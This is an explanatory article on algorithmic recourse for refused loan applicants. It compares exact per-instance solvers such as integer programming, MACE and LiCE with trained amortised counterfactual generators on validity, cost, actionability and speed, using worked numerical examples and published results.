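# Amortised and per-instance search for algorithmic recourse: speed against accuracy for whole populations

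## What recourse is and the two ways to compute it

Algorithmic recourse is advice for a person whom an automated system has turned down, recommending a set of changes that would reverse the decision. The standard example is a loan. A lender feeds an applicant's details, such as income, savings and debts, into a classifier, a program that uses patterns in past cases to sort each application into "accept" or "refuse". A refused applicant may want to know why, but will often want more urgently to know what to do before applying again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling applicants which different details would have led to acceptance. For example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have made the loan if their income had been £45,000. The altered description, the same person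 with the higher income, is a *counterfactual*. Applicants can use a counterfactual without understanding the classifier, which would be difficult because even the small neural network in the paper's first experiment had 941 adjustable weights.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) developed the idea for credit scoring. US law already requires lenders to send each applicant they refuse a notice giving the principal reason, and the paper proposed that the notice also list changes that would secure approval. A lender that refuses a hundred thousand applications would then need a hundred thousand recommendations, each fitted to a different person. It can solve a separate problem for each applicant, or train one model that predicts the answer for anyone.

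### The optimisation problem

Both approaches start from the same problem. Let x stand for the applicant's feature values (the numbers that the classifier takes as input), x' for a candidate counterfactual and f for the classifier. The task is then to

minimise cost(x, x')

subject to f(x') = accept and x' ∈ A(x),

where A(x) is the set of counterfactuals allowed for that person. Ustun and colleagues write the problem in terms of the change, x' − x, rather than the end point, but it comes to the same thing.

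A recommendation x' is *valid* if f(x') = accept, and a method's *validity* is the share of its recommendations that are valid. This figure means little without *coverage*, the share of people for whom the method returns a valid recommendation, because validity leaves out anyone who receives no recommendation. Suppose a hundred people need advice. One method returns valid recommendations for ninety of them and nothing for the other ten. Another returns a recommendation for everyone, but only ninety are valid. Both methods have 90% coverage, but the first has 100% validity and the second has 90%, because it gives ten people advice that will not get them a loan.

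*Cost* is a number for how much a person must change, usually a distance between the old and new feature values. There is no agreed distance, and the choice can completely change the advice. Wachter and colleagues found this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, entrance-exam score and earlier grade-point average. One student had an exam score of 30.5 and a grade-point average of 3.3. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual with an average predicted grade raised the exam score only to 31.2 and the grade-point average to 4.4. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, so that a typical difference counted equally in each, the closest counterfactual kept the grade-point average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.0.

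Ustun and colleagues measure changes in percentiles of the population instead. An example from *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) shows why: moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile in school grades is easier than moving from the 90th to the 95th. The survey also notes that effort can depend on direction, since spending money is easier than saving it, whereas most distances are the same both ways. So a claim that one method's advice has a lower cost than another's holds only relative to the chosen cost function, and it is not at all clear that any of the usual choices tracks the effort a particular person would have to make.

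The allowed set A(x) carries two further requirements. *Actionability* means that a recommendation changes only what a person can change, such as a bank balance but not a birthplace, and only in directions they can change it. A person can change their credit score only indirectly, for example by repaying debt regularly. *Plausibility* concerns how probable the recommended feature values are among real accepted people. A recommendation can meet one requirement without the other. The survey by Karimi and colleagues gives the example of a Middle Eastern doctoral student who is denied a US visa. Students with the same record and a different birthplace may well exist and hold visas, so a counterfactual that changes only the birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a person might take a series of feasible steps and end up with a combination of features that hardly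 any real applicant has, where there is little reason to trust the classifier's output.

Researchers differ in how they include plausibility in the problem. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) looks for the x' that is most probable among accepted people, and treats closeness to x as one of the constraints. This is a different problem from minimising distance, so a comparison on distance alone will favour methods that minimise it, whatever the other merits of a method based on the *PAR* formulation.

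Most of this work makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the classifier stays the same until the applicant returns. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that the promise of a different outcome depends on this. The second is that a person can change one feature without changing the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* how this can make the advice too demanding. In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. If only one feature changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this population save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 in savings, and the two together are enough. Calculating such effects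 requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations saying how each feature depends on others. Lenders seldom have such a model, and most methods don't use one.

### A worked example

A smaller case shows how the pieces fit together. Let a lender compute the score

2 × income + savings − 10

in some convenient unit of money, and accept anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with income 3 and savings 2, at the point (3, 2), scores −2 and so has a deficit of 2. The score rises fastest in the direction (2, 1), where each unit of distance adds √5 to it. The shortest straight-line move therefore has length 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 and ends at (3.8, 2.4).

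That move requires changing both income and savings. An applicant who would rather change only one could raise income by 1 or savings by 2. The income-only move is slightly longer than the shortest one, 1 against 0.89, but it is smaller if we measure a move by adding its separate changes, because the shortest move then totals 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Actionability can also change the answer. An applicant on a fixed salary can only raise savings, and has no recourse if savings cannot realistically rise by more than 1.

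All these counterfactuals lie exactly on the decision boundary. Their *margin*, the distance by which a recommendation goes past the boundary, is zero, so an applicant who falls slightly short of the advice is refused again.

### A fresh search for each person

*Per-instance search* means solving the optimisation problem anew for every x. In the example, this takes one line of arithmetic because the boundary is straight and both features vary freely. In practice, classifiers are often forests of decision trees or neural networks, and many features take only whole-number or yes-or-no values. The survey by Karimi and colleagues lists several such settings in which the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The label "per-instance" therefore covers two quite different kinds of method.

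An *exact solver* can prove its answer. Ustun and colleagues pass the problem for a linear classifier (one that, like the example, adds up weighted features) to integer-programming software, which handles quantities restricted to whole numbers. The software returns the lowest-cost allowed action or proves that none exists. The second result is arguably as useful as the first, since the lender learns that its classifier leaves this person with no way to get approved. The proof holds only for the problem as given to the solver, including the cost function and the limits on how each feature can change. The method also generally requires full access to the classifier's internals.

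A *heuristic* looks for a good answer without any such guarantee. Wachter and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

λ (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x'),

where f(x') is now the classifier's numerical score, y' is the score they want, d is a distance and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search begins at a random x' and moves downhill in small steps. It then repeats with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. Because it can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its neighbours but not the best overall, they run it from several random starts and keep the best result. Perhaps another start would have found something cheaper; nothing in the procedure rules that out. Nor does failure show that the applicant has no recourse, a point that Ustun and colleagues press against methods of this type.

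Heuristics are still in common use. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses three of them to compare groups of people. What-If finds the nearest accepted person in the data. NICE also starts from a nearby real case, but substitutes one feature at a time to keep the number of changes small. MOC evolves a set of candidates over successive generations, and the study takes the candidate closest to the applicant from the final set. All three are per-instance methods, and none can guarantee that its recommendation requires the least effort.

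In *Efficient XAI Techniques*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) group all case-by-case methods as "non-amortized" and describe them as slower but better at preserving the quality of the explanation. The claim about quality holds by construction for exact solvers, as long as they and the trained model face the same problem. Whether it holds for heuristics is an empirical question, since a search that stops in a poor local minimum may well do worse than a good trained model.

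### One model for everyone

The alternative is to do the expensive work once. An *amortised model*, or generator, is a function g_θ that takes any person's features and returns a counterfactual. Its behaviour depends on a set of weights θ, which training chooses so as to

minimise E_x [ L(g_θ(x); x) ].

Here E_x is the average over people drawn from the population, and L(x'; x) is the cost of moving from x to x' plus a penalty if x' is invalid or outside A(x). The form of the penalty varies between training schemes. Once θ is fixed, a new applicant requires only an evaluation of g_θ, with no search. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains the name by its ordinary meaning of spreading out a cost, because the computation used in training serves every later case. Per-instance search adjusts x' for one applicant, whereas training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over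 the population, so g_θ can do well on average and still give some people bad advice.

Amortisation can work because everyone faces the same classifier, so similar people tend to have similar answers. In the loan example, one rule gives the shortest move for every refused applicant: add 0.4 times the deficit to income and 0.2 times the deficit to savings. An applicant at (3.1, 2), with a deficit of 1.8, should go to (3.82, 2.36), close to the first applicant's (3.8, 2.4). A model that had learned this rule from a few hundred cases would be correct for all the rest, while solving each case separately would mean finding the rule again every time. Amos gives this shared structure as the general reason amortisation is worthwhile. He adds that a trained model may succeed where a gradient search from scratch does poorly, because it can draw on what other cases have in common.

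The similarity has limits. Suppose that the lender also accepts anyone with savings of at least 3. For the applicant at (3, 2), the old route is still the shortest, at 0.89 against 1 for the new one. For a neighbour at (2.8, 2), the old route has grown to 1.07, so the best advice jumps to (2.8, 3), which means saving more with income unchanged. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that, under weak conditions, such jumps occur only at points where two or more counterfactuals tie for nearest. Exact ties are rare in the usual two-class setting, but everyone near a tie has a near-twin whose best advice is very different. A generator whose output varies smoothly with x will have trouble there.

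Amos also describes an intermediate approach, in which the method keeps using the objective after training instead of relying on a single prediction. For recourse, the simplest version is *local repair*, a short search that starts from the trained model's output and corrects it or makes it easier to carry out. PAR's central component is a generator, but its final stage is a local search.

How much a trained model gives up relative to the best possible advice is its *amortisation gap*: the average amount by which its recommendations are worse than the best available for each person. Writing b(x) for the best counterfactual,

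gap = E_x [ L(g_θ(x); x) − L(b(x); x) ],

with the average taken over people who have recourse. The penalty inside L has to be heavy enough that no invalid answer can beat b(x). Otherwise a model could look better than perfect by recommending too little. Advice to move from (3, 2) to (3.7, 2.3) costs only 0.76, less than the true minimum of 0.89, and ends in another refusal.

The term comes from Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), who studied models that infer hidden variables behind images in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. They estimated the best available answer by running a separate optimisation for each image until it stopped improving, so their benchmark was itself a heuristic. Recourse researchers can sometimes use an exact solver to find the true b(x), and the choice of benchmark affects the measured shortfall. Suppose a generator sends the applicant at (3, 2) to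 a valid point at a straight-line distance of 1.05. Against a heuristic that found only the income-only move, at distance 1, the shortfall appears to be 0.05. Against the exact answer it is 0.16, about three times as large.

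## The case for solving each person's problem separately

The argument for exact search starts from the applicant, for whom a recommendation is in effect a promise that the lender will approve them if they make certain changes. Someone who spends a year saving £5,000 on a lender's advice is not helped if that advice works for 95% of applicants, or is close to the easiest option on average. They may have needed only £2,000, in which case they saved £3,000 more than necessary, or £5,000 may be too little, and they are refused again after a year of saving. On this view, the lender owes each applicant the easiest change that works for them, with proof that no easier one would. It must also tell them if no change would work, because, as Ustun and colleagues point out, a person without recourse will be refused for as long as the lender uses the model.

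No solver can prove that an applicant who follows its advice will succeed, because the proof covers only the classifier's response to one exact set of feature values. Ustun and colleagues note that the applicant can still fail by changing some other feature that the advice did not mention. They suggest listing the features that must stay as they are, or adding a margin. An exact solver can easily add a margin by finding the easiest change that raises the score to at least some positive number instead of zero.

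### Integer programming for linear classifiers

The integer program of Ustun and colleagues begins with a menu. For each feature that the applicant can change, it lists a grid of permitted changes and computes the cost of each one in advance. Let a_jk be the size of the k-th change to feature j, c_jk its cost and w_j the classifier's weight on that feature. The variable v_jk equals 1 if the recommendation includes that change and 0 if it does not, and u_j equals 1 if feature j stays as it is. The program is then to

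minimise Σ_j Σ_k c_jk v_jk

subject to Σ_j Σ_k w_j a_jk v_jk ≥ −(current score)

and u_j + Σ_k v_jk = 1 for every j.

The first constraint requires changes large enough to raise the score to zero, and the second requires exactly one choice per feature. Because the program uses precomputed costs, the cost function can take almost any form, including percentile measures that simple distance formulas cannot express.

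The earlier applicant, with income 3 and savings 2, has a score of 2 × income + savings − 10 = −2 and so needs 2 more points. Suppose that income can rise by 0.5 or 1, savings can rise by 1 or 2, and the program minimises the total change. Raising income by 1 adds the 2 points with a total change of 1. Raising income by 0.5 and savings by 1 also works, but the total change is 1.5, and raising savings alone requires a change of 2. The program therefore recommends raising income by 1.

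There are only nine combinations here, but ten features with ten options each give ten billion, so a solver has to rule out most of them without checking them individually. The standard method is *branch and bound*. The solver first lets the v's take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the cost of any valid answer. It then picks a fractional v and splits the problem in two, setting v to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other. It discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than the cost of the best valid answer so far. Once no branches remain, the best answer found provably has the lowest cost, and if the solver has found no answer, none exists. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, a commercial solver proved one or the other in under 0.1 seconds per person.

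### Bisection with a logic solver

Most classifiers are not linear. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which handles decision trees, forests and neural networks by translating them into logical formulas. For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions along each path and the decision at its end. For a neural network, it describes each unit in turn. The usual unit, a *ReLU*, outputs the weighted sum z of its inputs if z is positive and zero otherwise, which becomes "(output = z and z ≥ 0) or (output = 0 and z < 0)".

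MACE joins this formula to two more, which require the counterfactual to lie within a distance δ of the applicant and to respect the limits on what can change. It passes the result to a *satisfiability solver*, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. MACE then adjusts δ by bisection. If the solver finds a counterfactual, δ becomes the new upper limit on the smallest possible distance, and if it proves that none exists, δ becomes the new lower limit. The next query tries the midpoint between the two limits.

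In the loan example, with cost again as total change and both features free to take any value, the lowest cost is 1. The solver starts with limits of 0 and 4, finds a counterfactual within 2 and then within 1, and proves that there is none within 0.5 or 0.75. After these four queries, the applicant has a recommendation that costs at most 1 and a proof that no counterfactual costs 0.75 or less. Each further query halves the gap between the limits. MACE scales distances to run from 0 to 1, so it needs ten queries to narrow the gap to 0.001 and seventeen to reach 0.00001.

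Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 people with unfavourable predictions from each of three datasets: Adult (census records), Credit (credit-card customers) and COMPAS (criminal defendants). MACE found a counterfactual for everyone. An alternative that takes less computation is to point each person to the most similar real case with a favourable prediction. For a small neural network, with distance measured as the sum of scaled feature changes, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 93% closer to the person than those real cases on Adult and 96% closer on Credit, but only 3% closer on COMPAS. COMPAS has only five features, so presumably almost everyone in it closely resembles someone with the opposite prediction.

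The same experiments also show that an exact method can miss closer counterfactuals. On a logistic regression model for the Credit data, MACE's counterfactuals were 42% closer on average than those from the integer program of Ustun and colleagues. Both methods prove their answers optimal, but the integer program does so only among the discrete changes it is given. If income in the loan example could rise only in steps of 0.75, the program would correctly report a lowest cost of 1.5, although a rise of 1 would have been enough. Ustun and colleagues show that a fine enough grid removes this loss, so the likely causes here are a coarse grid and the rounding that Karimi and colleagues applied to the program's output. On Adult, which has many categorical features that the program's published software could not represent properly, the program produced usable counterfactuals for only 18% of people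 under the same distance.

### Encoding a neural network

The either-or statement for each ReLU is expensive for a logic solver, which may have to try both halves. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, replaced it with inequalities that a mixed-integer solver (one that handles whole-number and continuous variables together) can process by branch and bound. Let z be the unit's weighted sum, known to lie between a negative number L and a positive number U. Let h be the unit's output, and let s be a switch that is either 0 or 1. The constraints for one unit are

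h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ U s

h ≤ z − L (1 − s).

When s = 1, the second and fourth lines force h = z, and the first then requires z to be at least zero. When s = 0, the first and third lines force h = 0, and the second requires z to be at most zero. The four inequalities and the switch therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. To encode a network, these blocks are stacked so that the outputs of one layer enter the sums of the next. The final constraint is that the network's score falls on the accepting side.

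The limits L and U matter a great deal for speed. A unit needs no switch if L is zero or more, because it is always on, or if U is zero or less, because it is always off. The simplest way to get limits is to work through the network layer by layer, assuming the worst at each unit, but this ignores the links between units. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, two inputs lie between −1 and 2, one unit computes their sum, and another computes minus their sum. The two units always add to zero, but the layer-by-layer method only limits the total to between −6 and 6. Mohammadi and colleagues instead replace each ReLU with a looser linear version and solve two small optimisation problems per unit to limit its highest and lowest values. Searching only within a small distance of the applicant tightens the limits further, and one version of their method starts with a very small distance and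 doubles it until it finds a counterfactual.

On a network with two layers of ten units, the mixed-integer methods matched MACE's distances and ran much faster. They also produced answers in some settings where MACE failed to produce any.

### Adding plausibility

*Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, 2024) makes plausibility part of the problem its solver handles. Its method, LiCE, first fits a *sum-product network*, a model that estimates how probable any combination of features is. The network starts from histograms for single features. Its product nodes multiply the probabilities of separate groups of features, and its sum nodes take weighted averages of the probabilities under different patterns in the data.

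A mixed-integer solver of this type can add variables but not multiply them, so LiCE uses logarithms to turn products into sums. The logarithm of a weighted average doesn't simplify in this way, so LiCE replaces the average with its largest term. This can only understate the probability, by at most a factor of n at a node with n terms. Any counterfactual that passes a minimum-plausibility test under the approximation therefore also passes under the full model. However, the solver may reject a counterfactual that requires smaller changes and would have passed under the full model. In the tests, the average error in the log-probability was at most about 3%.

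One version of LiCE minimises distance among counterfactuals at least as probable as the median training case. Another has no threshold and weighs distance against probability in its objective. Němeček and colleagues ran both on 500 people from each of three datasets, using a small neural network and a limit of two minutes per person. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, the threshold version had the same average distance as the solver without any plausibility term, 4.4, and its counterfactuals were far more probable, with a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 29.9 against 43.6. On Give Me Some Credit, a much larger set of borrowers, the threshold raised the average distance from 5.9 to 11.0.

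LiCE has an advantage in these figures because the sum-product network that guides its search also scores the results. The answers are also not always proven optimal. Němeček and colleagues take up to ten of the best solutions available when the solver stops and report the most probable one. This explains why, on Adult, the version that trades distance for plausibility gave slightly closer answers on average than the solver that minimised distance alone.

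### What gradient search leaves unproved

Wachter and colleagues use gradient descent to reduce the sum of distance and a penalty for missing the target score, but the method provides none of these proofs. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) observe in *DASH* that such a search can stop at a point that is neither valid nor closest, because its stopping rule doesn't require either.

The loan example shows how the validity problem arises. Suppose the search aims for a score of exactly zero and measures straight-line distance. The total is lowest at a score of −0.22/λ, where λ is the penalty weight, so the applicant ends up at −0.22 with λ = 1 and at −0.022 with λ = 10. However large λ becomes, the score stays below zero and the lender refuses, because close to the boundary, shortening the move slightly always reduces the distance by more than it raises the penalty. Aiming for a target slightly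 inside the accepted region solves the problem here, but requires a slightly longer move.

Running the classifier once on a recommendation shows whether it is valid, but no such quick test can show whether it is the smallest change that would work. On the two-layer network, Mohammadi and colleagues compared their solver with DiCE, a gradient method, which they set to return one counterfactual instead of its usual varied set. DiCE's recommendations were further from people's original features than the solver's, and it found none for 2 of the 500 people in Adult. Valid recommendations can also be impossible to act on. In tests by Němeček and colleagues, DiCE found valid counterfactuals for 99.2% of people in German Credit, but only 3.4% received one that left fixed features alone and moved the rest in possible directions.

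### Proving that someone has no recourse

The applicant on a fixed salary who cannot raise savings by more than 1 has no recourse, because every point they can reach has a score of −1 or less. Anyone can check this in such a small case, and the integer program can prove that no recourse exists for realistic numbers of features. Heuristics cannot prove this. Ustun and colleagues point out that even approximating a complicated classifier with a linear one near the applicant, then solving the linear problem exactly, may find useful actions but cannot prove that none exist.

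They use such proofs to audit classifiers before anyone deploys them. In one experiment, they trained nine credit models on data from 30,000 people, with settings that pushed the models to use progressively fewer features. The test error hardly changed. With the mildest settings everyone had recourse, but as the models dropped features that people could change, a growing number had none. Among those who still had recourse, the median shift they needed in some feature nearly doubled, from 20 percentiles to 39. People lost recourse because of a feature that recorded whether they had *ever* defaulted on a loan, which no one can undo. A lender could replace it with one for *recent* defaults. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer any of these models, and could easily have picked one that left some people permanently without recourse.

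Some simple cases need no audit. A linear classifier that uses only features people can change, and that accepts at least some combinations of them, gives everyone recourse. If it also uses a fixed feature and the others have upper and lower limits, some people may have none. If the lender assumes too strictly that nobody can raise their income by more than 5%, the solver will wrongly report that many people have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, since the cost function will then at least give an unrealistic recommendation a very high value.

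### Constraints that a person adds

Applicants know things about their lives that the lender does not. One may be unable to move house, and another may be about to retire. With a solver, the lender can add such facts as constraints when the applicant mentions them. For example, "savings may not rise by more than 1" adds one inequality without changing the classifier. Mohammadi and colleagues describe this as a way to take individuals' own constraints into account. Constraints can also link features, as in an example from the survey by Karimi and colleagues, where a person on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.

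Adding constraints can change the advice substantially. For a random forest trained on Adult, Karimi and colleagues found in their MACE experiments that the nearest counterfactual required a change of age for about a fifth of people. When they ruled out age changes and solved those cases again, the average distance doubled. A lender can also use constraints to offer a customer a choice. In one example, a model predicts that a credit-card customer with a recent bill of $370 and a recent payment of $40 will default. MACE first returns a payment of $1,448 with spending almost unchanged. After the bank excludes that answer and runs the solver again, the second answer is to clear the bill and pay $1,241. A third run gives the option of clearing the bill, paying $390 and providing evidence of a graduate degree.

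Exact solvers and heuristics that search afresh for each person can both respect personal constraints. This is an advantage over trained models, but defenders of those models reply that a generator can *mask* forbidden changes, meaning that the lender overwrites the affected features with the applicant's original values before giving the advice.

Masking guarantees that the advice respects the constraint, but the advice may no longer work. Suppose that a generator has learned the shortest move in the loan example and sends the applicant at (3, 2) to (3.8, 2.4). If their salary is fixed, masking returns income to 3 and leaves (3, 2.4), which scores −1.6. The lender would refuse again, although raising savings by 2 instead of 0.4 would have secured the loan. To avoid this, the generator has to take the constraint into account when it produces the advice. Developers can train it with the list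 of fixed features as an extra input, but 16 features give 65,536 possible lists, before counting limits on how far each feature can move. The generator may generalise well to lists that were rare in training. If it does not, developers have to retrain it for each new set of fixed features.

Němeček and colleagues tested one trained generator, based on a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it). For each person, they took the most probable valid counterfactual out of ten that it generated. On Adult, it found a valid counterfactual for 79.8% of people, but an actionable one, which respects the limits on change, for only 22.6%. On German Credit, the figures were 28.2% and zero. The plain mixed-integer solver reached 100% on both measures for Adult and 99.4% for German Credit, where the remaining people had no actionable counterfactual. Němeček and colleagues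 ran the generator largely on default settings, so these results are weak evidence of what a carefully tuned model could do, but they do show that a model that has not learned the constraints can produce many counterfactuals that are valid but not actionable.

When a trained model produces an invalid recommendation, the applicant also can't tell why. There may be no recourse, or the applicant may be unlike most people in the training data. The lender could pass only these cases to an exact solver, which seems a reasonable way to handle missing recourse. But this doesn't help people who receive a valid recommendation that takes far more effort than necessary, because neither they nor the lender will know that an easier one exists.

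### Why exact search is slow

Finding the nearest counterfactual for a ReLU network is hard because each ReLU whose state is not settled in advance can be on or off, so 20 such units allow about a million patterns and 128 allow about 3 × 10³⁸. Within any one pattern the network is linear and the problem is easy, but the solver has to rule out every pattern that might contain a closer counterfactual. Branch and bound usually discards most patterns in large groups, but it isn't guaranteed to, because the problem is NP-hard. More features make the search harder by giving the solver more directions to rule out and loosening the bounds on each unit. Greater depth also makes it harder, because loose bounds in one layer become looser in the next.

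The run times that Karimi and colleagues report for MACE depend heavily on the classifier. They are average seconds per person on one processor, with distance measured as the sum of scaled changes and a final gap of 0.00001. Each category of a categorical feature counts as a separate input.

| Classifier | COMPAS (7 inputs) | Credit (20 inputs) | Adult (51 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7 | 25 | 7 |
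| Decision tree | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Random forest | 20 | 90 | 85 |
| Neural network, two layers of 10 units | 257 | 4,736 | 44,470 |

For the first three classifiers, the wait is tolerable for one person. For the neural network on Adult, it averages more than twelve hours and varies enormously between people. At that average, a lender with a hundred thousand refused applicants would need about 140 years of processor time. With a linear classifier and the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, which takes under 0.1 seconds per person, the lender would need less than three hours. Exact search is therefore too slow for large populations with some classifiers, but it is fast enough with linear ones, which many credit scores use.

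Mixed-integer encoding raises the limit on network size but does not remove it. Mohammadi and colleagues found that their solver ran faster than DiCE on the network with two layers of ten units, where MACE timed out for some people. As networks grew, DiCE scaled better, and numerical errors began to undermine the solver's guarantees. In theory, the solver finds a counterfactual for everyone who has one, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and in practice rounding errors build up through the layers. In tests on COMPAS with networks of increasing depth, average coverage was 99.1% for one version of the solver and 93.7% for another, against 96.4% for DiCE.

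More recent tests on larger networks had similar results. Pal and colleagues ran two of Mohammadi and colleagues' mixed-integer methods on networks with layers of 64 units, allowing 60 seconds per case. At depths of 2, 4 and 8, the solvers certified the lowest cost in 3,448 of 5,400 cases, or 64%. Pal and colleagues did not run them at depths of 16 and 32 because of the computation required.

A solver that times out can still give the applicant usable advice. Pal and colleagues note that it may find a valid counterfactual early and spend the rest of its time proving that no better one exists. If it stops before finishing the proof, its lower bound shows how much better the best answer could be. Under tight constraints, however, the solver may find no counterfactual before time runs out. When LiCE required median plausibility on Give Me Some Credit, it returned a counterfactual for only 60%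 of people. For the other 40%, it found none within two minutes and did not prove that none existed.

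## The case for one trained model that answers everyone

An online lender can refuse an application within a second and may refuse thousands in a day. Supporters of trained models argue that advice must keep pace with these refusals, because applicants want to know what to do next as soon as they are refused. A lender that needs an hour of computing per person will send the advice later or, more likely, offer it to a few customers or to nobody. However good exact search is, it helps only the applicants for whom the lender runs it.

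In *CounterNet*, Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021) read European data-protection law as requiring companies to tell people both the decision and what they could do about it. They also point out that solving a separate problem for each person is too slow for devices such as smartphones. The legal reading is contested, but the point about speed does not depend on it.

A trained model also takes about the same time for everyone and always returns a recommendation, whereas an exact solver with a time limit may return nothing. The lender can detect any invalid recommendations and spend extra time on only those applicants. Fast answers also let applicants try out different plans. For example, someone who plans to pay off a credit card first can enter the new balance and see how the advice changes.

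The case for a trained model holds if it gives most people advice that is good enough to act on where the realistic alternative is a rough heuristic or no advice, even if the model doesn't match an exact solver.

### Why prediction is fast

A neural network produces its output in a *forward pass*, a single run through its layers that computes one weighted sum for each unit. The trained generator in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2019) would need about 4,300 multiplications for a person described by 30 numbers. A modern processor performs billions of multiplications a second, so most of the measured time is probably software overhead.

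Gradient search uses the same kind of arithmetic but repeats it at every step. Mahajan and colleagues compared their generator with six variants of gradient search on images of handwritten digits. The searches took about 500 to 5,200 steps and 2 to 13 seconds per image, while the generator took 0.033 seconds. The search results came from an earlier paper, so the machines presumably differed, but the number of steps is enough to explain a large gap.

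The lender can also run many people through the generator as one *batch*, stacking their features as the rows of a matrix so that each layer needs only one matrix multiplication for all of them. Graphics processors do these multiplications very efficiently. A lender could batch gradient searches too, but would still have to run every step. Branch and bound is much harder to batch, because the solver splits each person's problem differently.

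### Learning without known answers

The usual way to train a network is to show it many inputs with their correct outputs. For recourse, this would mean thousands of refused applicants, each paired with their best counterfactual, and nobody has such a dataset. A lender could create one with an exact solver, but it would have to run the slow searches it wanted to avoid.

The usual solution is to put the goal into the loss. The lender can judge a proposed counterfactual without knowing the best one, by measuring its cost and running the classifier on it. In each training step, the generator proposes a counterfactual for every applicant in a batch of refused applicants. The loss is the total cost of these counterfactuals plus a penalty for any that the classifier would refuse. The training algorithm then works backwards through the classifier and the generator to find how a small change in each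 of the generator's weights would affect the loss, and adjusts those weights to reduce it, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

The loan example from earlier, with its score of 2 × income + savings − 10, is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the generator has only two weights, a and b, neither of which can go below zero. For an applicant whose score is D points short, it recommends raising income by aD and savings by bD. With cost measured as total change, that applicant's loss is

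(a + b) D + λ max(0, D − 2aD − bD),

where the second term is the remaining deficit times the penalty weight λ. Both weights start at zero, so at first the generator advises everyone to change nothing. While people still fall short, a small increase ε in a changes the loss by (1 − 2λ) εD, and the same increase in b changes it by (1 − λ) εD. With λ = 0.75, raising a reduces the loss and raising b increases it. Training therefore raises a until it reaches 0.5, where the deficit disappears, and leaves b at zero. The applicant at (3, 2), who is 2 points short, now gets the advice to raise income by 1. This is the cheapest valid move, and the generator has found it without seeing a single correct answer.

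Developers have to choose the penalty weight, λ, by trial. If it is too low, many recommendations are invalid. With λ = 0.4, for example, raising either weight increases the loss, so the generator keeps recommending no change and every applicant fails. In more complicated models, a very high λ can lead to advice that goes much further than necessary.

This method works only if the classifier's output changes smoothly enough with its inputs that training can calculate the effect of a small change. That rules out decision trees and any classifier that the developer can query but not inspect. Some designs below avoid this requirement by learning from trial and error or from real people who were accepted.

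### A generator that can produce several answers (2019)

Mahajan and colleagues built their generator from a variational autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder has an *encoder*, which compresses an input into a short code, and a *decoder*, which reconstructs the input from the code. Mahajan and colleagues gave both parts the desired decision as an extra input and changed the goal, so that the decoder has to produce something close to the original person that the classifier accepts. The loss for one person is

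Dist(x, x') + λ Hinge(x') + KL.

The first term is the cost. The hinge term penalises a counterfactual until the classifier's score for the desired decision exceeds its score for any other by a margin β, after which the penalty is zero. Without the margin, small errors would leave many people just short of the boundary. The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution for the desired class. Because the encoder outputs a range of codes, the lender can draw several and offer the applicant a choice.

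Mahajan and colleagues mainly wanted counterfactuals to respect cause and effect. For example, nobody can get a master's degree without getting older. They added penalties for breaking such rules, and also tried training the generator on examples marked "feasible" or "infeasible". With 100 marked examples, nearly 80% of its counterfactuals obeyed a rule that age cannot fall. They used the rule itself to mark the examples, as a stand-in for a person's judgement, but the same method could in principle teach a generator constraints that nobody has managed to write down.

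One of the paper's examples shows that a generator can miss constraints that its loss doesn't include. The person is a single, 41-year-old blue-collar worker with some college education, whose race is recorded as "Other". The version trained with explicit penalties suggests a white-collar job and a master's degree at 46, which is consistent with the link between education and age. It also changes his marital status to married and his race to white. Nothing in the loss ruled out these two changes, and both probably help to predict a high income in this dataset.

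All the methods in the paper achieved near-perfect validity, though Mahajan and colleagues had selected settings that gave more than 90%. The generator also took less total time, including training, than the per-instance method CEM when there were more than about forty people. Later researchers used the generator as a baseline, under the names VAE-CF and DiCE-VAE, and found it much less reliable. In tests by Guo and colleagues, its validity was 100% on two datasets, 66% on Adult and 13% on Credit. Verma, Hines and Dickerson (2021), in *Amortized Generation of Sequential Algorithmic Recourses for Black-box Models*, found validity between 76% and 78% on three datasets. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark of 27 methods, includes a generator of the same type, CFVAE, which reached 100% validity with a linear classifier but only 38% with a neural network.

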